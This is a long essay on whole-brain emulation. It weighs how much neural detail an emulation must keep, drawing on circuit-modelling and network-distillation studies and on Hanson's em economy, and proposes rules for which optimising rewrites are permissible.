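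The usual reply is that a mechanism can affect firing without mattering much. Body temperature and blood chemistry vary all day, and people remain conscious and recognisably themselves, so their minds can't depend on every molecule being in a particular place. A program might represent most of the chemistry with a few averages. It also doesn't have to predict the exact sequence of someone's thoughts, since a room a tenth of a degree warmer might eventually change that sequence and the thoughts would still be that person's.

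This reply is fairly convincing if the emulation only has to say things the person could have said. It is weaker if the aim is to lose nothing, because averages that preserve typical behaviour might still remove what makes one person's moods or sensations differ from another's. Leaving out neuromodulators is also a much bigger simplification than averaging the positions of molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as a question for experiments, and the McGovern Institute quotes another MIT researcher, Jeffrey Brown, as saying that scientists have no consensus on what would be "good enough".

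### The same rhythm from different circuits

A study of lobsters suggests that a circuit can tolerate large changes in its parts. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*) modelled the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order to drive muscles in the stomach. Their model had three neurons and seven connections. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, gave each connection five or six possible strengths, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

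About four million circuits (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range. These circuits included every combination of the model neurons. Six of the seven connections ranged from absent to strong enough to almost entirely determine the receiving neuron's voltage.

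The normal range was fairly wide, so Prinz and colleagues also looked for closer matches. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and searched for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most of the connections in them still varied over the full range.

It was less clear how much real lobsters vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations could show that animals build their circuits with such different parameters. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) investigated this experimentally in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* and reported that connections can make up for differences in how easily neurons fire.

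Later models confirmed that the parameters can vary widely, but also showed that some matter more than others. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) extended the search to 31 parameters of a crab's version of the circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reported that the rhythm survives changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simpler model circuits with similar timing, in which seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

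These results give some support to coarse simulation, because they suggest that a modeller could get many of the details wrong and still get the rhythm right. But this also makes it harder to know whether a model that gets the rhythm right works the way the brain does. Fly modellers have to estimate quantities that the wiring diagram doesn't show, and they may find values that reproduce the recorded activity but differ from the fly's own.

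Prinz and colleagues also tested each model circuit under only one set of conditions. Neuromodulators make the real circuit produce many other patterns, and the researchers acknowledged that requiring the right response to each neuromodulator might rule out many of their model circuits. Two circuits with the same rhythm could respond differently to dopamine, in which case they wouldn't be equivalent for all inputs.

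Even a large internal difference isn't necessarily a loss. If two healthy lobsters have different circuits, neither is a damaged version of the other. Similarly, an optimiser that changed one person's circuits into another's might leave a good mind, but it might not be the mind that was meant to be preserved.

### A network in place of a neuron

A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its branches, or dendrites, and electrical events in these branches affect when it fires. The simplest models ignore the branches and treat the neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Dividing the neuron into compartments preserves more of the electrical events in the branches but takes more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second, a range that covers point models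 and models with five compartments.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to match the accuracy of a detailed neuron model with less computation. They simulated a neuron from a rat's cortex in detail, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict in which milliseconds it would fire. One artificial unit was enough to copy a point neuron, but the rat neuron needed seven layers with 128 channels each. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, puts this at around 600 to 900 point neurons. The network was still several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, a speedup that would tempt a company running emulations.

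The network scored 0.991 on new random inputs. This means that, given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, the network had a 99.1% chance of rating the first as more likely to contain a spike. Guessing would score 0.5. Because neurons are silent in most milliseconds, even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them relative to real spikes. For the point neuron, whose copy scored even higher, Beniaguev and colleagues used a setting that gave false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. That is about two false alarms per second, nearly as many as the neuron's 2.1 or so real spikes. Many of the false alarms were probably real spikes that the network predicted slightly too early or too late, but small timing errors might matter in a brain with billions of neurons.

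They also simulated the rat neuron without NMDA receptors, which make the effect of one input depend on the activity around it. A network with only one hidden layer could copy this version. The network gave almost no weight to inputs at the far end of the neuron's longest branch because they had so little effect on firing, although large electrical events called calcium spikes still sometimes occurred there.

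This is like dead-code removal, but without proof that the removed part never affects the output. The same inputs did matter when the NMDA receptors were present, so an optimiser that tested the neuron only when those receptors had little effect might remove something the neuron needed at other times.

The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needed five to eight layers and also did well on inputs very different from its training data. This is good evidence that a learned copy can handle some unfamiliar inputs. But the network copied a simulation, so it could match a living neuron no better than the simulation did. Its internal settings were also fixed after training, whereas a living neuron's connections change with experience.

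We can't tell from this whether replacing neurons with networks would remove an experience. That depends on whether experience requires only the signals between neurons or also the electrical events inside them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A learned substitute for a whole region would discard the region's neurons too. This would resemble distillation, which means training a network, usually a smaller one, to copy the outputs of another. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy the outputs of another the same size, then compared how the two worked internally.

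Both networks draw a picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program produced variations on them. To make the copy, Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same arrangement of artificial neurons, gave its connections random strengths, and adjusted those strengths by a standard training method until the network drew the same skull.

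The original network and the copy produce effectively identical pictures. Each neuron inside a network also has a value for every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could display that neuron's values as a picture. In the original, the left and right sides were already symmetrical in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, most neurons produced disorderly patterns, and the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the final layer.

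Kumar and colleagues then changed the strength of one connection at a time. In the original, this could make the mouth taller or one eye wink while the rest still looked like a skull. In the copy, it distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. They found the same difference when they changed many connections at once in random directions, and reported similar results for two other pictures.

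The paper concludes that the original "knows" the skull is symmetrical and that the copy is an imposter. Whether or not either network knows anything, the original uses shared machinery for both sides and the copy mostly doesn't. That machinery produced both halves of the original picture, but training gave the copy another way to produce them, much as the liar could answer questions about four-dimensional cubes without the visualiser's images.

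A copy need not be less orderly than its original. Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures over many generations, which, unlike ordinary training, seems to favour networks that vary in sensible ways. A brain might be more like the original network or more like the copy, and the need to save memory might give an optimiser reason to combine duplicated machinery. The experiment shows that, for inputs Kumar and colleagues could check completely, a network can reproduce another's output exactly without preserving its internal organisation.

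It can't show that copying removes a thought in the sense that worries Dai, because hardly anyone believes that a network for drawing a skull has experiences. Even in a brain, we would need to know both that an internal pattern had disappeared and that this pattern was the thought or was necessary for it. Theories of consciousness disagree about which patterns meet that second condition.

Two programs that always give the same answer can still differ in how much an error affects them. To multiply a number by 6, one program might multiply by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies by 60 and then by 0.1. After the first step, the second program's number is 30 times larger. If an error adds 1 at that point, the first program's answer will be wrong by 3 and the second's by 0.1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies networks that work like longer versions of these programs, and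 finds that networks computing the same function can differ both in their internal representations and in how badly noise affects them.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an example more directly relevant to integrated information theory. It compares two systems of four on/off units. In the first, every unit responds to the other three, while in the second, signals pass along a chain. If an experimenter sets one unit and reads a unit two steps later, the reading matches the setting about 58% of the time in both systems, whatever state the other units started in. But the first system has an integration of 0.28 bits, and the second has none.

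This example goes a little further than Hanson and Walker's rewired systems, which had no inputs except the passage of time. But its two systems match only for one chosen input and one chosen output, and someone who could read the other units might easily tell them apart.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Kumar and colleagues could check every pixel, but engineers could test a copy of a brain region on only a sample of the signals that might reach it.

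*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) illustrates the differences that a good test score can hide. It compares 20 pairs of networks that began with different training histories and then went through the same further training. By the end, the networks averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, but the two members of a pair still gave different answers to 2.7% of the inputs because they made different mistakes. Their internal representations also remained different.

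Neither network in a pair was trained to copy the other, so distillation might produce closer agreement. But the result shows why a company shouldn't test an optimised emulation by counting how many questions it answers correctly. The original and the emulation could get the same score on a memory test while remembering different things, so the company would have to compare their answers one by one, including those the original got wrong.

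Internal disorder might also make a copy worse at handling unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. It correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the total wrong every time when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. Perhaps it used different machinery for counting different things. Kumar and colleagues admit that such mistakes are harder to find in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain after the mistakes have gone. However, one can't infer disorder from correct answers without looking inside those models.

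*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent as long as someone only observes a network's designated outputs, yet respond differently when someone intervenes. Changing a connection in the two skull networks is one such intervention, and a simulated injury might be another for an emulation.

Learning also changes connections, and an emulation would learn every day. Suppose someone trained both skull networks to draw a wider face. The original might widen both sides together, while the copy might have to learn each side separately. Kumar and colleagues argue that differences like this affect how easily a network can build on what it has learned. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims that orderly representations also help a network keep old abilities when it learns new ones.

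A difference that has no effect on today's answers may affect what the system can say after a year of new experience. A guarantee that covered every possible lifetime would have to preserve these effects, so it would protect more of the original than a test in which the emulation is frozen and questioned. An engineer could still try to reproduce the original's way of learning by different means, but that would be much harder than copying its present answers.

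### Models trained on recordings and behaviour

In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) is much more optimistic about learned substitutes. He proposes training a model to predict an animal's behaviour together with its brain activity, recorded from single neurons or from much larger areas. Given enough data, he thinks such a model could have the same behaviour and conscious states as the animal, without anyone working out the mechanisms. He calculates that recording 15 rodents at 128 sites for two years, a thousand times a second, would produce around 100 trillion measurements, which he compares to the amount of text used to train large language models.

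Mitelut's main argument is that the cause of a brain state doesn't matter. Surgeons can produce emotions, images or even an urge to act by stimulating the brain of someone who is awake. He takes this to suggest that conscious states depend on the sequence of neural activity and not on how the brain reached it.

The surgical evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The electric current starts the activity, but the patient's own neurons then respond through their usual connections. This shows that an experience can have an unusual first cause, but it doesn't show that a program which predicts the activity can do without the neurons' organisation. The amount of data is also less impressive if each of the 128 sites combines signals from many neurons, because a model might predict the combined signal well but miss differences between the cells. Mitelut himself expects more detailed recordings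 to produce more accurate models, and doubts that current brain scans would be enough for a perfect one.

A model trained only on behaviour would have even less information about the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary of a million words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, could hold at most about 13 million bits, or one bit for every 6,500 neurons in the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have produced it.

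If someone asked this model about a childhood holiday that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would remember the real holiday, or say that it couldn't remember. The invented answer might sound exactly like the writer, and a tester who had only the diary couldn't tell that it was wrong.

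## Which optimisations to allow

How far anyone would simplify a working emulation depends largely on what it costs to run. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy in which firms copy emulated workers for most jobs. He estimates that once firms have scanned 1,000 competing people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that incomes will fall towards subsistence unless someone limits copying. An emulation can copy itself at once and the copy needs no childhood, so the population could double within days.

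Both forecasts are speculative, but they explain why small savings might matter. A rewrite that cut running costs by 10% would let a firm run 111 copies on the budget for 100. A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Alexander on Age of Em* thought researchers could license such a rewrite across a whole industry for 5% of the modified workers' wages.

The best things to cut depend on the emulation's speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. A firm with fast workers would therefore save most by skipping calculations. Hanson expects older emulations to retire to slow speeds. Storage might then cost more than processing, which would make it tempting to merge states and delete memories.

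An emulation could also change when it moves to new hardware. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that one can move an old program by guessing how it works and writing a new one, or by making the new computer imitate the old one, which requires no understanding of the program. Imitation can still change what runs, because fast systems of this kind often translate the old instructions into new ones and drop some. A new chip may also round numbers differently, so that a simulated neuron fires slightly early and the two versions diverge. The company must then decide how much difference to tolerate. *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) objects that natural systems have no blueprint showing which details a copy can safely omit, so this decision would be partly guesswork.

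### Why emulations might stay human

Hanson expects emulations to remain recognisably human, at least at first, partly because brains will be hard to redesign. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), he compared the task to extracting a general financial system from decades-old programs, given only their tangled machine code. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular, citing a device with a few hundred electrodes that can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software.

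Hanson also thinks much of what looks wasteful in a human worker is useful. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book, expected firms to alter emulations until they wanted to think only about their work. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks make people more productive, wandering minds find hidden problems and opportunities, and love helps people maintain relationships. He thinks it would make more sense to repair and repurpose these parts of the mind than to throw them out, though he offers no assurance about the long term.

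These are reasonable grounds for expecting emulations to keep behaving like people, but they give little reason to expect that a thought that affects nothing would be kept. Engineers can train a network to copy a brain region's signals without understanding the region. And if mind-wandering is valuable because it produces ideas, a firm has reason to keep only the mind-wandering that produces them.

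In *How Human Are Meditators?*, Hanson considers cutting back the default mode network, a set of brain areas that is active when the mind wanders. He quotes a finding that people reported being lost in thought 46.9% of the time. Meditators try to quiet this network, so he asks whether an emulation with less of it would be an empty shell or a spiritual success. The answer may depend on how much less, since quieting the network for an hour is very different from removing it. Meditators can also tell us what has changed, but an emulation rewritten to preserve its behaviour would go on describing daydreams whether or not it still had them.

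### Allowing any rewrite with the same outputs

Bostrom describes how, without any rule on optimisation, competition might lead emulations to hire outside modules to do their arithmetic, then to choose their words, then to run their personal lives. Those who preferred to do these things themselves would lose out, and the result could be a rich, complex society with nobody conscious in it. Many of these emulations would behave differently from the people they came from, so even a rule that only required the same outputs would prevent some of these changes.

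A rule that only requires an emulation to preserve behaviour permits nearly all the savings in computation. It protects everything that friends and employers could notice, but nothing else. Even if the rule covers all possible inputs, the emulation needn't play the tune in someone's head until somebody asks about it.

If the rule covers only expected inputs, it protects very little in Hanson's economy. "Spurs" do most of the work there. They are copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it is over. A spur is unlikely to be asked about its childhood, so the rule would probably not protect its childhood memories. Hanson also describes a sealed "safe" for an emulation that wants to convince another that the other would agree if it knew a secret. A copy of each goes inside and they talk, but only one bit comes out, such as yes or no. If the rule treats the safe as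 a single system, it protects only that bit. An optimiser could then replace the conversation with a shortcut to the right answer, if it found one. Protecting the two copies would mean applying the rule to each separately.

Testing raises moral problems too. A company could question a thousand copies and then delete them, but *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that deleting copies of a conscious emulation plausibly destroys many distinct persons. Failed rewrites raise a similar problem. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of emulation, warns in a passage quoted by MercatorNet that if it would be wrong to let a human patient die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition, so we might end up with a large number of damaged emulations to look after.

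### Matching the small parts as well

A stricter standard comes from the 2013 LessWrong thread about emulations, where Yudkowsky said he would trust a copy if its synapses behaved like biological ones and the person reported no difference. He called passing both tests sufficient but didn't claim it was necessary.

As a rule for optimisers, this would allow more efficient ways of calculating what a synapse does, but not merging neurons or replacing whole regions. It would keep the tune playing, provided that every part ran. A program could contain a perfect copy of every synapse and still skip those whose signals weren't going to affect any output. The rule therefore has to require the same signals at the same simulated times, as well as the same parts.

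This rule would take a lot of computing power, because it would exclude shortcuts such as the fast network that copied a rat neuron. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a more efficient replacement for a group of neurons if someone first simulated the synapses very accurately and then proved that the replacement was equivalent. But if "equivalent" only means sending the same signals out of the group, engineers could use this exception to get around the rule. They could replace a group of ten neurons, then a group of ten of those replacements, and so on. After eleven rounds, a single replacement could cover 100 billion neurons, more than the whole brain contains. To prevent this, the rule would need to limit how many of the original brain's neurons one replacement can cover.

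Any maximum will look arbitrary. Someone in the thread asked why Yudkowsky stopped at synapses instead of going down to atoms. The arbitrariness is a minor problem for a test that is only meant to be sufficient, since he can stop wherever he becomes confident. It is a bigger problem for a rule that forbids every rewrite that fails the test, because many of those rewrites may be harmless.

### Following a theory of consciousness

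A regulator could instead choose a theory of consciousness and allow any rewrite that kept the functional organisation experience requires under that theory. If the theory were true, this would preserve experience while saving much more computation than a synapse-by-synapse match. But theories differ on which rewrites are safe, and a company that chose for itself would be tempted to pick the theory that let it run the least computation. If that theory were false, the company could follow the rule and still end the experience.

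Requiring a rewrite to satisfy several theories would reduce the risk. Suppose a rewrite would end experience unless at least one of the theories it satisfies is true, and a regulator is 90% confident that one is. If the company applies the rewrite to a million emulations, the expected number of people who lose experience is 100,000. But the emulations all share the same risk, so there is a 90% chance that nobody loses experience and a 10% chance that all million do. A regulator might therefore want to keep some emulations unoptimised, even if the rewrite is very likely to be safe.

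*Which Computations Do I Care About?* questions whether there is a single right theory to find. According to the essay, we have to choose what we mean by "suffering", which makes the choice of theory partly a moral one. Most of us feel obliged to care to a similar degree about two things that differ only trivially, but this doesn't settle much, because a long series of trivial changes can add up to a completely different program.

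### Asking the person first

The fourth rule allows no rewrite without the person's informed consent. People who care only about behaviour could accept every optimisation, while those who value their silent thoughts could pay to keep them. Nobody could tell them for certain what they would lose, but their consent could still be informed, just as patients can consent to experimental surgery if their doctors are honest about how little they know.

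The company would have to explain every rewrite, including changes caused by new hardware, and wait for an answer. Consent might also mean little in an economy like Hanson's. An emulation that earns barely enough to pay for its hardware may have to accept a rewrite or lose its job to a cheaper copy. A company could also ask a hundred copies in different moods and employ only those that agreed.

Bradley and Saad raise further problems with consent through Emma, an imaginary emulation based on scans of thousands of people. Her developers deceive her, erase her memories and reshape her goals. If they shape her until she consents, her consent comes too late to authorise the shaping. She also can't give informed consent when they have deceived her so thoroughly, and agreeing at one stage doesn't guarantee that she would agree after further drastic changes. A person who agrees before the scan avoids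 the first problem, but can't foresee every rewrite a company might propose decades later.

A company that obeyed this rule, or any other rule against cheaper programs, would be at a disadvantage against rivals that ignored it. Bostrom argues that only a global authority could prevent competition from undermining such protections, and he would rather tax outsourcing than ban it. Hanson thinks that global limits on copying would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Limits on rewrites would be even harder to enforce. An illegally optimised emulation might behave exactly like a legal one, so inspectors would have to examine the program itself.

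### Whether "I feel the same" is evidence

Suppose a woman thinks a rewrite of her emulation has a 50% chance of preserving her experience. Afterwards, the emulation says "I feel the same." If the rewrite guarantees that sentence, the emulation would have said it whether or not the experience survived, so the chance is still 50%.

An emulation's report that it feels the same is stronger evidence that the experience survived if the engineers matched only small parts and never selected the program for what it said. Suppose the emulation would then say "I feel the same" 95% of the time if the experience had survived, but only 20% of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the report would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.1), or about 83%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky's two tests work better together. If the engineers match the synapses and not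 the person's report, the report could still come out differently if the experience were lost.

A complaint from the rewritten emulation is just as uninformative if the original would have made it in the same situation. If the woman would feel hollow on hearing that someone had optimised her, a perfect rewrite of her would say that it felt hollow. A complaint that the original wouldn't have made does reveal a fault, because it means the outputs have changed.

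Consent given before the rewrite can authorise the risk, even though it isn't evidence about what will happen. Consent given afterwards can't reliably authorise it, because the guarantee means that the rewritten version will say "I'm glad I agreed" if the woman would have said it.

Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which someone authorises a trusted agent, perhaps an unmodified copy, to reverse changes that turn out badly. If the agent only talks to the rewritten emulation, a rewrite that preserves behaviour perfectly will always pass. The agent would have to compare the two programs, and would still need a view on which differences matter. But the pact would at least require the company to keep the old version. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes or so. If later research showed that the rewrite was a mistake, the company could restart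 the woman from the archive, though she would have lost whatever she might have experienced in the meantime.

### A pain that changes nothing

Suppose engineers examine an emulated man called Peter and find a circuit that, according to their best theory, is a pain. Nothing outside the circuit ever responds to it. Peter doesn't wince, and no possible question would make him mention it. A second, equally isolated circuit appears to be a joy. Together they use 1% of the computing power needed to run him. Defenders of the reportability claim may deny that these are Peter's thoughts, but engineers could build such circuits whether or not any human brain contains them.

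If experience matters in itself, it makes no difference that Peter never notices. Suppose the pain is worth −3 an hour, and the joy either 2 or 5.

| What the engineers do | Total if the joy is worth 2 | Total if the joy is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both | −1 | 2 |
| Delete only the pain | 2 | 5 |
| Delete only the joy | −3 | −3 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |

Deleting only the pain is best in either case. But an ordinary optimiser would delete both circuits because neither affects Peter's behaviour. Deleting both would do some good if the pain were stronger and some harm if the joy were stronger.

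If what matters is that people get what they want, the answer depends on Peter's preferences. He can't tell anyone that he wants this particular pain to stop, but he may have a general wish never to be in pain, noticed or not. Deleting the pain would then satisfy that wish without his knowing, while deleting the joy would frustrate a similar wish for as much joy as possible. He might instead say that he doesn't care about anything he could never notice, in which case the engineers could delete both and give him a share of the savings. The engineers can ask him about these general wishes.

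The pain might also include a silent desire for it to end. That desire is a reason to delete the pain if all desires count, but not if only preferences that can guide behaviour count. The joy is a harder case, because deleting it could also delete a silent desire for it to continue. One could say that this frustrates the desire, or that no desire remains to be frustrated.

In practice, the engineers wouldn't be certain that either circuit felt like anything. Bradley and Saad consider it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. If there were a 1% chance that Peter's circuit was a feeling of pain, and it ran for an hour a day in each of a million copies, the expected total would be 10,000 hours of pain a day. This is a good reason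 to investigate the circuit, but not yet to delete it, because if it were equally likely to be a feeling of equally strong joy, the expected harm and benefit would cancel out.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) discusses how to treat emulated animals when their moral status is uncertain. According to BioEdge, he recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. He told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so it was "better safe than sorry". Gizmodo reports that he suggested virtual painkillers for emulated mice.

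This is sensible advice about cruelty, and it supports removing Peter's pain. But it could mislead someone deciding whether to optimise him. If we assume that the rewritten Peter has all the mental properties of the original, we rule out the possibility that the rewrite removed any of them. To be cautious about both risks, the company would have to treat the rewritten Peter as able to suffer, while allowing that the rewrite may have removed some of his joy.

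Deleting a pain could also do harm if it wasn't silent. Bradley and Saad warn that disabling Emma's pain centre would probably impair her ability to function. If engineers tested Peter on only a sample of inputs, they might miss the one situation in which his pain would have made him stop and rest.

Bradley and Saad also point out that developers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which isn't the same as preventing suffering. The easiest way to stop an emulation complaining might be to disconnect its pain from its speech and movement, leaving it with silent pain like Peter's. A rule that required the same outputs would forbid this, because complaints are outputs. But if the rule compared each rewrite only with the version before it, a company that had already disconnected the pain could keep it running indefinitely and pass every later check.
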